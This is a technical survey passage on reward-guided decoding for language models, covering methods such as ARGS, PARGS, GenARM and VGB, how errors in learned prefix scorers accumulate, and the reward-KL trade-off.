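Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, found the same pattern in image generators. They aligned the image model SDXL at six KL coefficients from 500 to 10,000 and mixed the aligned and reference models at every generation step. For m between 0 and 1, the mixture's average score from an image reward model differed from a retrained model's by 0.00036 on average, about a quarter of the standard deviation of the scores. When m was above 1, image quality eventually declined and artifacts appeared.

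They warn that extrapolation can give the mixed distribution an invalid variance. If both models have the same variance at a step, as in their standard setup, the mixed variance doesn't change with m, so the damage must come from moving the mean too far.

### Restoring the missing normalizers

A decoder can correct the approximation by generating several drafts and weighting each one by the product of the local normalizers that the per-token rule divided out. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) tested this correction on a related mixture in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*. Their decoder first samples K reasoning traces from one model. It then writes a single answer, sampling each token from the renormalized product of the K next-token distributions, one per trace. If all the traces were identical, this would be the same as sampling at temperature 1/K.

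The test used Qwen3-8B on programming problems with K = 4. The corrected version kept eight drafts and, whenever their weights became too uneven, copied the heavily weighted drafts and dropped the others. It did this an average of 2.74 times per problem, so the normalizers differed between drafts. Both versions produced usable code on 62 problems. The programs were identical on 41 of them and differed only in variable names or imports on 15. The researchers read the other 6 pairs and judged that the two programs in each pair implemented the same logic.

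This is the most direct evidence that omitting the normalizers can be harmless in practice, but the setting favors the per-token rule. The traces were complete before the decoder wrote any code, and they probably settled most of the important choices. Eight drafts may also be too few to include a different solution. The test doesn't cover DeRa's case, where distributions are mixed from the first token and the choices that determine the reward may still be open.

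### Steering a large model with two small ones

The log-ratio can also come from a small tuned model and its untuned version, as in Liu and colleagues' implicit scorer, and steer a larger model that nobody has tuned:

log π(v | yᵗ) = log π₀(v | yᵗ) + m · [log π_s(v | yᵗ) − log π_u(v | yᵗ)] − log Z(yᵗ)

Here π₀ is the large model, π_s the small tuned model and π_u its untuned version. This method is called emulated fine-tuning, and it reduces to DeRa when π₀ and π_u are the same model. If the small model was tuned optimally at KL coefficient β_s, the total weight on the reward is m/β_s, so the same m gives the reward more weight when β_s is smaller.

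Even at m = 1, this rule is inexact when the models differ, because the log-ratio contains the soft value for the small model's completions. Suppose the large model chooses A and B equally often in the toy example but writes the good ending after A nine times in ten. At λ = 1, its optimal probability of A is 0.713. With a small pair based on the original toy model, the rule gives 0.607, because the small model writes the good ending after A only half the time.

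*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared emulated fine-tuning with a search method that uses the same log-ratio. The search keeps several partial responses, samples short continuations of each from the large model, and retains those with the highest total log-ratio. A tuned and an untuned GPT-2, each with 124 million parameters, guided larger models on film reviews and summaries of Reddit posts.

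With the best of five weights, m = 4, emulated fine-tuning gave the most positive reviews. That was the largest weight tested, so a larger one might have done better. The search was clearly better on summaries. The researchers suggest that changing sentiment mostly requires replacing individual words, while a good summary depends on choices that span many tokens. This explanation would fit the theory, since per-token mixing errs most where the future reward is uncertain, but the experiment doesn't separate this effect from other differences between the methods.

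The search also used existing pairs of 7-billion-parameter models to guide stronger chat models on 805 general instructions. It raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9%, although the small tuned models won only about 10% of their comparisons. Emulated fine-tuning mostly gave results between those of the small and large models. It also requires all three models to share a vocabulary, because it adds their log-probabilities token by token. The search can instead convert each continuation to text and score it with models that use different tokens.

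## Scoring unfinished text with a model trained on finished text

Log-ratio scores need a tuned model, and average-value scores need a scorer trained on prefixes. Many developers have only an ordinary reward model, which they trained on pairs of complete responses. ARGS, the decoder that Khanov and colleagues proposed, applies this reward model to the unfinished text. It takes the k most likely next tokens, appends each one to the prefix and computes

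score(v) = log π₀(v | yᵗ) + w · R(yᵗv)

where R is the reward model's output and w is the weight. The decoder then either picks the candidate with the highest score or samples in proportion to exp(score).

In the main experiments, ARGS chose the highest-scoring token at each step, with w = 1.5 and k = 10, the settings that gave the highest average reward on validation prompts. It raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding from the base model, and GPT-4 rated its responses at least as good in 64.33% of comparisons. The GPT-4 result is better evidence, because the average reward came from the same reward model that guided decoding. Even that average fell once w became too large. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favors short-term rewards.

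Later users had to retune w. Xu and colleagues found that w = 1.5 produced gibberish on a benchmark with longer responses, and that 0.4 was the largest value that did not. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) sets w to 1.0 on one benchmark and 0.5 on four others. In *Reward Shaping for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), Wang, Lin and colleagues call 1/β the reward strength and cite ARGS for the claim that large values cause degenerate text. The ARGS experiments varied w, so they support this claim only if w acts as 1/β.

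### Why w is not 1/β

R equals the reward on complete responses, so the decoder's distribution differs from the distribution tilted with weight w only because of the residuals ρ(yᵗ) of unfinished prefixes. These residuals are zero if R is the soft value, but ordinary reward-model training does not make the score of a partial text a soft value or an average value.

An error shared by all the candidates at a step cancels, but errors that differ between candidates remain. For example, if the reward model rates every unfinished text 5 points too low and one candidate ends the response, the odds of stopping at w = 1 are about 148 times too high.

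In the toy model, A is an unfinished text whose two endings have rewards of 0 and 2, and B is a complete response with a reward of 1. The table shows what happens at w = 1 when the reward model gives A different scores.

| Score of A | Residual at A | Probability of A | Expected reward | KL | J at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2.434 | 0.119 | 1.091 | 0.367 | 0.724 |
| 0 | −1.434 | 0.269 | 1.205 | 0.199 | 1.006 |
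| 1.434 (soft value) | 0 | 0.607 | 1.462 | 0.222 | 1.240 |
| 3 | 1.566 | 0.881 | 1.671 | 0.617 | 1.054 |

With a score of −1, the decoder does worse than the base model alone, whose J is 1. The average-value rule can't do worse than the base model when its averages are exact.

In effect, the decoder samples from the base model tilted by a different reward, r(y) + Σ ρ(yᵗ)/w. For that reward, w is 1/β. But nobody chose that reward, and raising w changes it as well as lowering the KL penalty. With a score of 3 for A, both responses through A gain 1.57 units of reward at w = 1 and 1.23 at w = 3.

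### Prefix scores that training never constrains

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model trained on complete responses may assign any value to a prefix. The training loss compares only finished responses, so two reward models can fit the preference data equally well and give different scores to every unfinished text. In their example, the reward model gives 0 to every unfinished text and the correct reward to the complete response. A decoder that uses this model follows the base model's distribution at every step except the last, whatever the guidance weight.

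The proof shows only what can happen, so a trained network could still give useful scores to prefixes. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, measured this on seven models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Ordinary reward models picked the preferred response 84–94% of the time from complete responses, but 48–60% of the time from the first half of each response, where guessing would give 50%.

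Rashid and colleagues' remedy, PARGS, trains the reward model on prefixes as well as full responses. It cuts both responses in a pair to the same length and labels the prefix of the preferred response as the better one. With unlimited data, the gap between two prefix scores becomes the log-odds that a response starting with one prefix is preferred to a response starting with the other.

These log-odds differ from both the average value and the soft value. Suppose B's reward is 1.5 and the preference data comes from the base model's own responses. A response through A then beats B 40% of the time, so A scores 0.40 below B. A's average value is 0.50 below B's, and its soft value at λ = 1 is 0.07 below.

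Rashid and colleagues also prove that the PARGS next-token probabilities are proportional to a ratio of two tilted policies, one over prefixes of length i and the other over prefixes of length i − 1. (Their β multiplies the reward, so it is λ here.) The two policies generally come from different objectives, so the decoder's output doesn't follow from any single KL-penalized objective. They consider this a necessary compromise because the exact rule requires a sum over exponentially many completions.

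A separate reward model scored the text PARGS generated. The table gives the average reward over 100 prompts per task. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Decoder | Summaries | Dialogue | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the base model | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS, greedy | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS, greedy | 2.06 | −0.97 | 0.21 |
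| PARGS, sampled | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |

ARGS and the greedy version of PARGS differ mainly in how the reward model was trained. The PARGS training helped on summaries, made no difference on dialogue, and raised the average reward on general instructions by 0.20, with a standard error of 0.12 on each average. ARGS also beat Controlled Decoding on summaries, so scores without a guarantee can still be useful. Some of its lead over the two sampling methods may come from greedy selection.

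### Scoring a prefix by its best ending

The follow-up paper *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that PARGS can underrate the start of the best response because its scores depend on how often each ending appears in the preference data. For example, if this start leads once to a winning response and twice to losing ones, each time against responses with the same alternative start, PARGS gives it a 1/3 chance of winning and scores it 0.69 below the alternative.

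FaRMA replaces the reward model trained only on finished text with one that scores a prefix by its best possible completion. Training alternates between the usual preference loss on complete responses and a squared loss that pulls each prefix's score towards the highest score among its one-token extensions. There is a proof that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, no prefix can score above the start of the best response.

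They make a similar objection to Controlled Decoding. In their example, one prefix leads to rewards of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The average rewards are 0 and 4, so Controlled Decoding favors the second prefix. They call this suboptimal and argue that prefix values should not depend on the base model.

With a KL penalty, however, the right choice depends on the base model and on λ. The soft value of the risky prefix exceeds 4 only when λ is above about 0.34. With weaker guidance, the safe prefix should get the higher score, because steering reliably towards the 6 requires too much divergence from the base model. FaRMA's target, like the Q⋆ of *Transfer Q*, is correct only in the limit of no penalty. The target also takes its maximum over the whole vocabulary, including tokens that the base model would almost never write.

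FaRMA's clearest advantage is speed, because one run of its reward model scores every possible next token. ARGS runs its reward model once per candidate, so it needed about 597 runs per summary, compared with 53 for FaRMA. Steering a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 summaries, FaRMA reached an average reward of 2.05 in 5 minutes, close to the results of two methods that retrain the model. PARGS reached 1.56 and ARGS 1.46, each in about half an hour. The gap between PARGS and ARGS is smaller than either method's standard error (0.19 and 0.16, respectively).

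### A reward built from token probabilities

GenARM, the method of Xu and colleagues, avoids scoring unfinished text as if it were finished. Its reward model is a second language model π_r, and the reward of a response is its log-probability under π_r:

r(x, y) = Σₜ log π_r(yₜ | x, yᵗ⁻¹)

Training uses the ordinary preference loss on this sum. The decoder then samples from

π(v | yᵗ) ∝ π₀(v | yᵗ) · π_r(v | yᵗ)^λ

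The scale of the reward depends on a training constant, β_r, which multiplies the log-probabilities inside the preference loss, so the reward measured in log-odds of preference is β_r log π_r. In the main experiment, β_r was 0.05 and λ was 1, so the weight on preference log-odds, λ/β_r, was 20. With β_r = 0.01, which Xu and colleagues used for harmlessness, the same λ would give a weight of 100.

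Xu and colleagues prove that writing the reward as a log-probability loses no generality. For any reward r, the distribution proportional to exp(r) has log-probabilities that differ from r only by a constant for each prompt, so using them as the reward predicts the same preferences and gives the same tilted distribution. But this result concerns whole responses, whereas the decoder normalizes at every token.

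The exact next-token probability also contains a factor that the token rule leaves out, the base model's average of π_r(rest of the response)^λ over completions after the candidate v. GenARM recovers the optimum only if, after each prefix, this factor is the same for every candidate. Equivalently, the product of the local normalizers must be the same for every response.

The toy model doesn't meet this condition. With rewards of 0, 2 and 1, probabilities proportional to exp(r) give π_r(A) = 0.755. GenARM picks A with that probability at λ = 1, but the optimum is 0.607. The reward model sums exp(r) over both of A's endings, whereas the exact rule averages it over the base model's completions. GenARM can therefore favor a token merely because it has more possible endings.

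The token rule would be exact with a different π_r, one whose next-token probabilities were proportional to exp(V(yᵗv)), where V is the soft value. In the toy model, this π_r gives A a probability of 0.607, but it also implies that people prefer the good ending to B only 58% of the time, when the rewards imply 73%. Training on preferences would therefore move the reward model away from this π_r. This π_r would also need retraining for each base model and weight, whereas Xu and colleagues train their reward model without reference to any base model, so they can pair it with several.

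On 300 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's responses in 65% of comparisons with ARGS and those of ARGS in 26%. Against Direct Preference Optimization, which retrains the model, GenARM won 48% and lost 45%. Guidance from a 7-billion-parameter reward model closed more than 70% of the gap between a 70-billion-parameter model and its retrained version. Two successors, *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026), use the same form of reward to balance several preferences at once.

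### Training reward models to predict the final reward

Nikulkov instead keeps the ordinary reward model and adds two terms to its training loss. One penalizes the squared difference between the score of each prefix and the score of the finished response, as in CD-FUDGE. The other penalizes the squared difference between the scores of neighboring prefixes, much like CD-Q. He proves that the minimizer of the first term is the expected final reward given the prefix, and that the second has the same minimizer if training works backwards from the end.

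The new models picked the preferred response from its first half 58–89% of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter model did best. Their accuracy on complete responses was within 0.6 percentage points of the ordinary reward models'. A model trained with a log-ratio reward was right 74–80% of the time from the first half, but 6 to 11 points less accurate on complete responses. Nikulkov also plotted the scores for a list of Fibonacci numbers that had 10 in place of 8. The new model's score dropped sharply at the error, while the ordinary model's scores were noisy throughout.

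A decoder with such a scorer would follow the average-value rule, so w would again be 1/β in the objective that steers one token and lets the base model finish. This holds only if the expectation is over the base model's completions. Nikulkov's scores average over the continuations in the training data, and in his tests they matched the expected reward only approximately. His experiments cover mathematical error detection and reinforcement learning, not guided decoding.

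### Taking the top token instead of sampling

Greedy selection changes the meaning of the weight even with a perfect scorer. In the earlier example, the tokens "long", "fine" and "excellent" have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. Greedy selection picks "long" when λ is below 1.39, "fine" when λ is between 1.39 and 2.20, and "excellent" when λ is above 2.20.

| λ | Sampling: average score | Sampling: KL | Greedy choice | Greedy: score | Greedy: KL |
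|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | long | 0 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.07 | long | 0 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.30 | fine | 0.5 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.66 | excellent | 1 | 2.30 |

A tilted distribution with a finite weight gives all three tokens a positive probability, so no such distribution matches a decoder that always picks the same token. At λ = 2, sampling has a higher average score than greedy selection, with a quarter of the divergence.

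The greedy choice maximizes λ · s(v) + log π₀(v), so 1/λ is still a penalty per nat, but it applies to improbability under the base model instead of KL divergence. KL divergence equals the average improbability minus the entropy of the steered policy, so the entropy term lowers the penalty for a policy that spreads probability over several tokens. Greedy selection leaves out this term. It is the limit of a low temperature, not of a large λ, since a very large λ would select "excellent" every time.

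For a whole response, the KL divergence of a greedy decoder from the base model is −log π₀(y), where y is the one text it writes. This is large even without guidance (w = 0). If the most likely token had a probability of 0.6 at each of 128 steps, the divergence would be 65 nats, far above the 10 nats at which Mudgal and colleagues stopped their comparisons. The divergence measures how unlikely that exact text is under the base model, so it can't show how much the reward changed the decoder's output.

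The best weight for greedy decoding may differ from the best weight for sampling. At λ = 1.5, close to the value Khanov and colleagues chose for greedy ARGS, greedy decoding produces "fine" every time, while sampling produces "long" 36% of the time, "fine" 38% and "excellent" 27%.

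## How small errors in a learned scorer build up over a long response

A network trained to predict soft values always has some error, because its training data are finite, its architecture may be unable to represent the true values, and training may stop short of the best fit. Decoding a long response uses hundreds of these slightly wrong scores. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the errors can add up until the decoder's output is very different from the tilted distribution, even when every score is nearly right and the reward itself is correct.

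### Errors of a few percent

In one example, the base model writes H tokens, each of them a, b or c with equal probability, and a rule forbids c. The optimal policy writes a and b equally often at every position. For a prefix of t tokens without a c, exp(λV) is (2/3)^(H−t), the chance that the rest of the response also avoids c. Suppose the scorer's estimate of exp(λV) is correct except that it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε for every prefix ending in a. The decoder then writes a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), or 0.524 when ε is 0.1.

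The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance between this decoder and the optimal policy is at least of order min(ε√H, 1). With ε = 0.1, the distance is about 0.19 for 100 tokens, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000. At 1,000 tokens, 78% of the decoder's responses contain at least 512 a's, compared with 23% of the optimal policy's.

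The residual test shows why the square root appears. Each a adds about ε/2 to the sum of the residuals and each b subtracts about ε/2, so the sum follows a random walk and reaches a size of about ε√H/2 in a typical response. Keeping the distance small at 1,000 tokens requires a relative error well below 3%.

### A scorer that is one token late

A scorer can also fail completely even if its errors never exceed a factor of two. Suppose the base model writes random bits, the reward is the fraction of ones, and β = 1/H. If the scorer gives each prefix the correct value of the prefix one token shorter, both candidates for the next token get the same score, so the decoder samples from the base model at any guidance weight. Its J is 0.5 at every length, while the optimum is 0.62.

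The late scores still show whether the last token was good, but a decoder that only moves forward can't use that information. A lag like this can arise in training, as it did in the task with parity check bits.

### The weight multiplies the error

An additive error of δ in the soft value multiplies exp(λV) by exp(λδ), so the relative error ε in the first example corresponds to exp(λδ) − 1. Suppose that at each of 100 steps two tokens are equally good, but the scorer overrates one by 0.05 units of reward.

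| λ | Relative error in exp(λV) | Probability of the overrated token | Total-variation distance from the optimum | KL(π ‖ π*) in nats | Shortfall in J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.512 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 28% | 0.562 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.622 | 0.79 | 3.03 | 0.30 |

The same scorer does little harm at λ = 1, but at λ = 10 most of the decoder's output distribution no longer overlaps with the optimum. For small errors, the KL divergence from the optimum grows as λ². The shortfall in J is that divergence divided by λ, so it grows linearly with λ.

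For the worst case, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if no soft value is off by more than δ, the divergence KL(π ‖ π*) is at most 2Hλδ and the shortfall in J is at most 2Hδ. The weight λ cancels from the bound on J because each nat of divergence lowers J by only 1/λ. Both bounds still grow with the length H, which Rohatgi and colleagues describe as inherent to token-by-token guidance.

Madhow and colleagues bound the total-variation distance using the average error instead of the largest one. With rewards between −B and B and a learned soft value V̂, their result in the present notation is

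distance ≤ ½ · λ · exp(2λB) · √( Σₜ E₀[(V̂(yᵗ) − V(yᵗ))²] )

If the errors are equally large at every step, the square root grows with √H, as in the first example. With B = 1, the factor in front of it rises from 3.7 at λ = 1 to about 55,000 at λ = 5, so under strong guidance the bound is uninformative unless the errors are tiny. The errors are also averaged over text the base model writes. A strongly guided decoder often produces text the base model rarely writes, so the average error can be small even if the scorer makes large errors on that text.

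Rohatgi and colleagues construct a problem where guidance fails even though the scorer has a small mean squared error on text from both the base model and the optimal policy. Any algorithm that uses only the scorer and the base model's probabilities fails on some version of this problem. In that version, with 32-token responses, at least a quarter of the optimal policy's probability lies on responses that the algorithm produces over 500 million times less often than the optimal policy does. The weight in this construction grows slightly faster than the response length, so Madhow and colleagues' factor is also enormous. Developers commonly train scorers by minimizing squared error on the base model's text, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee good guidance at a high weight.

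### Scorers that escape the build-up

If the scorer is Bellman-consistent, the decoder samples exactly from the base model tilted by some reward r̂, which may differ from the intended reward r. If r̂ is within δ of r on every complete response, the log-ratio of the decoder's probabilities to the optimal ones is at most 2λδ. KL(π ‖ π*) is then at most 2λδ and the shortfall in J is at most 2δ, and neither bound has a factor of H. Rohatgi and colleagues prove the general version, in which the decoder's error depends on the scorer's error without amplification over the response. The scorer that overrates a is not consistent, because the extra value it assigns to a disappears one token later.

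They use this result to explain why Liu and colleagues' implicit scorer steered individual tokens better than the explicit one: a log-ratio of two language models is consistent by construction, while ordinary regression does not make an explicit scorer consistent. They add that implicit scorers may be harder to learn. The explanation fits the experiment only loosely, because a log-ratio is exactly consistent only when it steers the untuned model of the pair with a multiplier of 1, and Liu and colleagues steered larger models.

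### Going back a token

Rohatgi and colleagues propose a decoder called VGB, for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. It can delete the last token as well as add one. After a prefix yᵗ, it chooses among all one-token extensions and the prefix one token shorter, with probabilities proportional to these weights:

- for adding a token v, π₀(v | yᵗ) · exp(λs(yᵗv))
- for deleting the last token, exp(λs(yᵗ))

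The analysed version of the decoder also stays where it is half the time, which makes the random walk settle into a long-run distribution.

We can find that distribution by multiplying both weights by π₀(yᵗ). The weight for moving from a prefix to an extension then equals the weight for moving back, and both are the extension's base probability times the exponential of λ times the extension's score. A random walk with symmetric weights spends time at each point in proportion to the total weight of that point's connections. A complete response y has only one connection, to the prefix one token shorter, with weight π₀(y) · exp(λr(y)). So in the long run, the complete responses the walk visits follow the tilted distribution. A wrong score on an unfinished prefix changes only how often the walk visits unfinished text and how long it takes to settle.

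The guarantee requires exact rewards for complete responses and an estimate of exp(λV) within a factor of 1 + ε everywhere else. The number of steps per run then grows with H² · (1 + ε)⁴. The H² arises because, with accurate scores, the walk moves back as often as forward, so it needs about H² steps to cover a distance of H. Only about one run in H ends on a complete response, so the total is about H³ steps. A known modification reduces this to about H², which is suspected to be close to the limit for this kind of algorithm.

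An error of δ in the soft value makes 1 + ε equal to exp(λδ), so VGB's step count grows by a factor of exp(4λδ). With δ = 0.1, that factor is about 1.5 at λ = 1 and 55 at λ = 10. VGB makes up for the inaccuracy at high weights with extra computation, provided the final reward is exact.

The guarantee is weaker when the exact final reward isn't available and errors are bounded only on average over the optimal policy's responses. For all but a small fraction of those responses, the probability that VGB produces the response is not too many times smaller than the probability that the optimal policy does. Drawing several responses from VGB and keeping the best then gets close to the optimal policy's expected reward, at least when rewards are 0 or 1.

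In the experiments, VGB stops at the first complete response, which saves time but can bias the output. Suppose the toy model's response B ends with an end marker, so every response has two tokens, and at λ = 1 the scorer gives A a score of 0 instead of 1.434. Token-by-token guidance then produces A with probability 0.269. VGB produces A with probability 0.373 if it stops at the first complete response, and with the optimal probability of 0.607 if it runs the full walk.

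The researchers trained small scorers on the a-b-c task with lengths from 5 to 10. VGB's output was closer to the optimum in KL divergence than that of token-by-token guidance, and the advantage grew with length. In another experiment, on strings of balanced brackets, the base model was a small transformer that had seen mostly square brackets in training. Each decoder generated 3,000 completions of 17 tokens for an opening of 16 round brackets.

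| Decoder | Correct | Distinct correct completions | Steps per completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Token-by-token guidance | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 8 candidates at each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Choosing the best of 8 candidates at each token gave the most correct completions but kept repeating the same few. VGB's completions were as varied as those from token-by-token guidance and had far fewer mistakes, but VGB took 23 times as many steps. Adding momentum, which makes the walk tend to continue in its current direction, cut the steps by four fifths. In a further test with exact final rewards, VGB without momentum matched the correct distribution of bracket positions better than token-by-token guidance on all 12 openings. With momentum, it did about as well as token-by-token guidance.

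With Qwen2.5-0.5B writing Python test cases, VGB came closer than token-by-token guidance to the correct distribution of lengths, with an error of 70 against 92, and the two decoders were similar on two other measures. The same model also wrote 32-token texts without the letter "e", which it did by chance in 6 of 10,000 attempts. The scorer was the rule itself, multiplied by a constant for each remaining token. In token-by-token guidance this constant cancels, because all candidates have the same length. In VGB it sets how often the decoder goes back, so an error in the constant can affect VGB even though it has no effect on token-by-token guidance. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's texts more coherent over a broad range of constants.

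### Reweighting several drafts

Sequential Monte Carlo, a family of sampling methods that carry many weighted candidates forward together, corrects errors without going back. The twisted version that Zhao and colleagues apply to language models writes K drafts in parallel. At each step, it extends every draft with a token from some proposal distribution q and gives it the weight

w(yᵗ) = [π₀(yₜ | yᵗ⁻¹) / q(yₜ | yᵗ⁻¹)] · exp(λs(yᵗ) − λs(yᵗ⁻¹))

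The decoder then draws K drafts from the current ones in proportion to their weights, so it copies some drafts and drops others. At the last token, it uses the actual reward in place of the score. If q is the guided step, the weight reduces to exp(−ρ(yᵗ⁻¹)), which cancels one residual.

In the toy model with the wrong score of 0 for A, guidance sends 26.9% of the drafts through A. At the second token, these drafts get a weight of 4.194 and drafts through B get a weight of 1. This brings the weighted share of A to 0.607, the exact answer, but only with many drafts. With eight, about 8% of runs contain no draft that starts with A, and reweighting can't correct A's share in those runs.

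The product of the average weights at each step is an unbiased estimate of the normalizer Z, whatever scores the decoder used along the way. Zhao and colleagues use such estimates to bound log Z from below and, given one exact sample from the tilted distribution, from above. The gap between the bounds limits how far the sampler is from that distribution in KL divergence, so a developer can measure the accumulated error. However, Rohatgi and colleagues note that sequential Monte Carlo methods typically have no guarantee for a finite amount of computation, and they leave open whether these methods can match VGB's guarantee.

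Markovic-Voronov and colleagues avoid training a scorer. Instead, they use sampled continuations to estimate a lookahead term, the expected effect of future tokens. Weights based only on the rewards earned so far give partial responses the wrong probabilities, and including the lookahead term corrects them. They also prove that the weights with lookahead come closest, in mean squared error, to the weights that complete responses will have.

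Lookahead takes a lot of computation, so the decoder writes and resamples its drafts without it. When resampling duplicates a low-reward draft, the decoder proposes a new ending for the copy and uses lookahead to decide whether to accept it. With Qwen2.5-7B, it solved 87.8% of the problems in the programming benchmark HumanEval and 78.4% of those in the mathematics benchmark MATH500. These accuracy figures don't measure how close the decoder came to its target distribution.

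### Reweighting complete responses

If the only reward comes at the end, weights without lookahead stay equal until the last token. The method then becomes soft best-of-n, which draws n complete responses from the base model and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is the response's reward. As λ grows, this approaches ordinary best-of-n. Soft best-of-n doesn't score unfinished text, so scorer errors don't build up along the response.

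The error in soft best-of-n comes from its limited number of samples. The output is always one of n samples from the base model, so no response can become more than n times as likely as it was, and the KL divergence from the base model can't exceed log n. Reaching 10 nats therefore takes at least 22,000 samples, whatever the weight. In the toy model at λ = 1, soft best-of-2 produces the good ending 36% of the time, compared with 53% for the tilted distribution. With few samples, λ no longer equals 1/β, and raising it can't make up for the shortage.

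Guided Speculative Inference, introduced by Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis in 2025, reduces computation by taking its drafts from a smaller model. To correct for this, it multiplies each draft's weight by the ratio of the draft's probability under the base model to its probability under the small one. If the chosen draft's reward is too low, the decoder draws new samples from the base model. The correction works well only if the small model often generates text that has high probability under the tilted distribution. Otherwise, a few drafts with very large ratios can dominate the choice.

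### Rejection sampling with learned thresholds

Learnable Chernoff Baselines, a method from Madhow and colleagues, speeds up sampling for a given scorer. The sampler accepts a proposed next step with probability exp(λV̂ − b), capped at 1, where V̂ is the learned soft value and b is a threshold learned for each state. When λV̂ exceeds b, the formula gives a value above 1, and capping it introduces a small error. A training parameter limits how often this happens, so a user can trade accuracy for speed. Madhow and colleagues set the thresholds using the Chernoff bound, a limit on the probability of extreme values.

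In a test on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, the prompt asked for a three-sentence story whose sentences begin with A, B and C. Each correct first letter earned a reward of 1/3. Without guidance, the average reward was 0.766 and a story took 32 proposals. An 82-million-parameter network supplied the soft values.

| λ | Reward, one bound for all states | Proposals | Reward, learned thresholds | Proposals |
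|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.822 | 49.9 | 0.827 | 37.2 |
| 3.3 | 0.863 | 63.3 | 0.885 | 38.7 |
| 10 | 0.923 | 403.2 | 0.917 | 51.0 |

The rewards agree within the margin of error at every weight. At λ = 10, the learned thresholds needed about an eighth of the proposals, which was 1.6 times as many as unguided generation.

The thresholds reproduce the distribution defined by the learned soft values, including their errors, so they don't correct the scorer. In a two-dimensional test where the true answer was known, at λ = 5, the method needed 5.5 proposals per step, while rejection sampling with a single bound needed 69. Their outputs looked identical, but errors in the learned values made both differ substantially from the tilted distribution. Keeping the best of three samples raised the reward to the target level, using about 10 proposals per step.

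## How much reward each unit of KL divergence buys

Decoders with wrong scores, cheap approximations or too few samples get less reward than they could for the KL divergence they incur. Measuring the loss requires the reward-KL frontier, the highest expected reward attainable at each divergence. The tilted distribution traces the whole frontier as λ rises from zero, and a single function describes it:

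K(λ) = log E₀[exp(λr)]

This is the log of the normalizer Z as a function of the weight. Statisticians call it the cumulant generating function of the reward because its derivatives at zero are the reward's mean, variance and higher cumulants.

### The slope is the KL coefficient

The first derivative of K is

K′(λ) = E₀[r · exp(λr)] / E₀[exp(λr)]

which is the average reward after reweighting each base response by exp(λr). That is the expected reward under the tilted policy π*. Differentiating again gives K″(λ), the variance of the reward under π*. The identity KL = λ · E_π*[r] − log Z becomes

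KL(λ) = λK′(λ) − K(λ)

and its derivative is K′ + λK″ − K′ = λK″. A small increase in λ therefore raises the expected reward at a rate equal to the variance, and the divergence at λ times the variance. Dividing one rate by the other gives the slope of the frontier:

d(expected reward) / d(KL) = 1/λ = β

Raising λ never lowers the expected reward of the exact policy, because the derivative of that reward with respect to λ is a variance, which is never negative. The slope of expected reward against KL divergence is 1/λ, so the frontier is concave and each additional nat adds less reward than the one before. The slope is infinite at λ = 0, so near the base model a small gain in reward adds very little KL divergence.

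In the toy model, K(λ) = 2 log((1 + exp(λ))/2) and the expected reward is 2/(1 + exp(−λ)). The gain in the table is the increase over the base model's reward of 1.

| λ | Gain | KL | Average gain per nat | Gain per further nat (β) | √KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.245 | 0.061 | 4.04 | 2.00 | 0.246 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.222 | 2.08 | 1.00 | 0.471 |
| 2 | 0.762 | 0.656 | 1.16 | 0.50 | 0.810 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 1.306 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 1.143 |
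| ∞ | 1.000 | 1.386 | 0.72 | 0 | 1.177 |

The guidance weight gives only the marginal exchange rate between reward and KL divergence. At λ = 1, a small further increase in divergence adds reward at a rate of one unit per nat, but the average gain up to that point is about two units per nat.

### The square-root law

At a small weight, the variance of the reward is still close to its value under the base model, Var₀. The gain is then about λ · Var₀ and the divergence about λ² · Var₀/2. Eliminating λ gives

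gain ≈ √(2 · Var₀ · KL)

so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. In the toy model Var₀ is 0.5, and the law reduces to the last column of the table. It is 2% too high at λ = 1 and 16% too high at λ = 5.

If the base model's rewards follow a normal distribution, the law is exact at every weight. Tilting then moves the mean by λ · Var₀ and leaves the variance unchanged, so neither expression needs a correction. For other distributions, the next term in the expansion of the reward gain is KL · κ/(3 · Var₀), where κ is the third central moment of the reward. This term is positive when a few responses are much better than the rest.

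The law can be badly wrong when good responses are rare. Suppose again that one response in a thousand has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. A policy that produces the good response half the time gains 0.499 at a divergence of 2.76 nats, while the law predicts a gain of only 0.074.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves an upper bound of the same form. It assumes that the reward is sub-Gaussian under the base model, meaning that for some σ² and every t,

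K(t) − t · E₀[r] ≤ t²σ²/2

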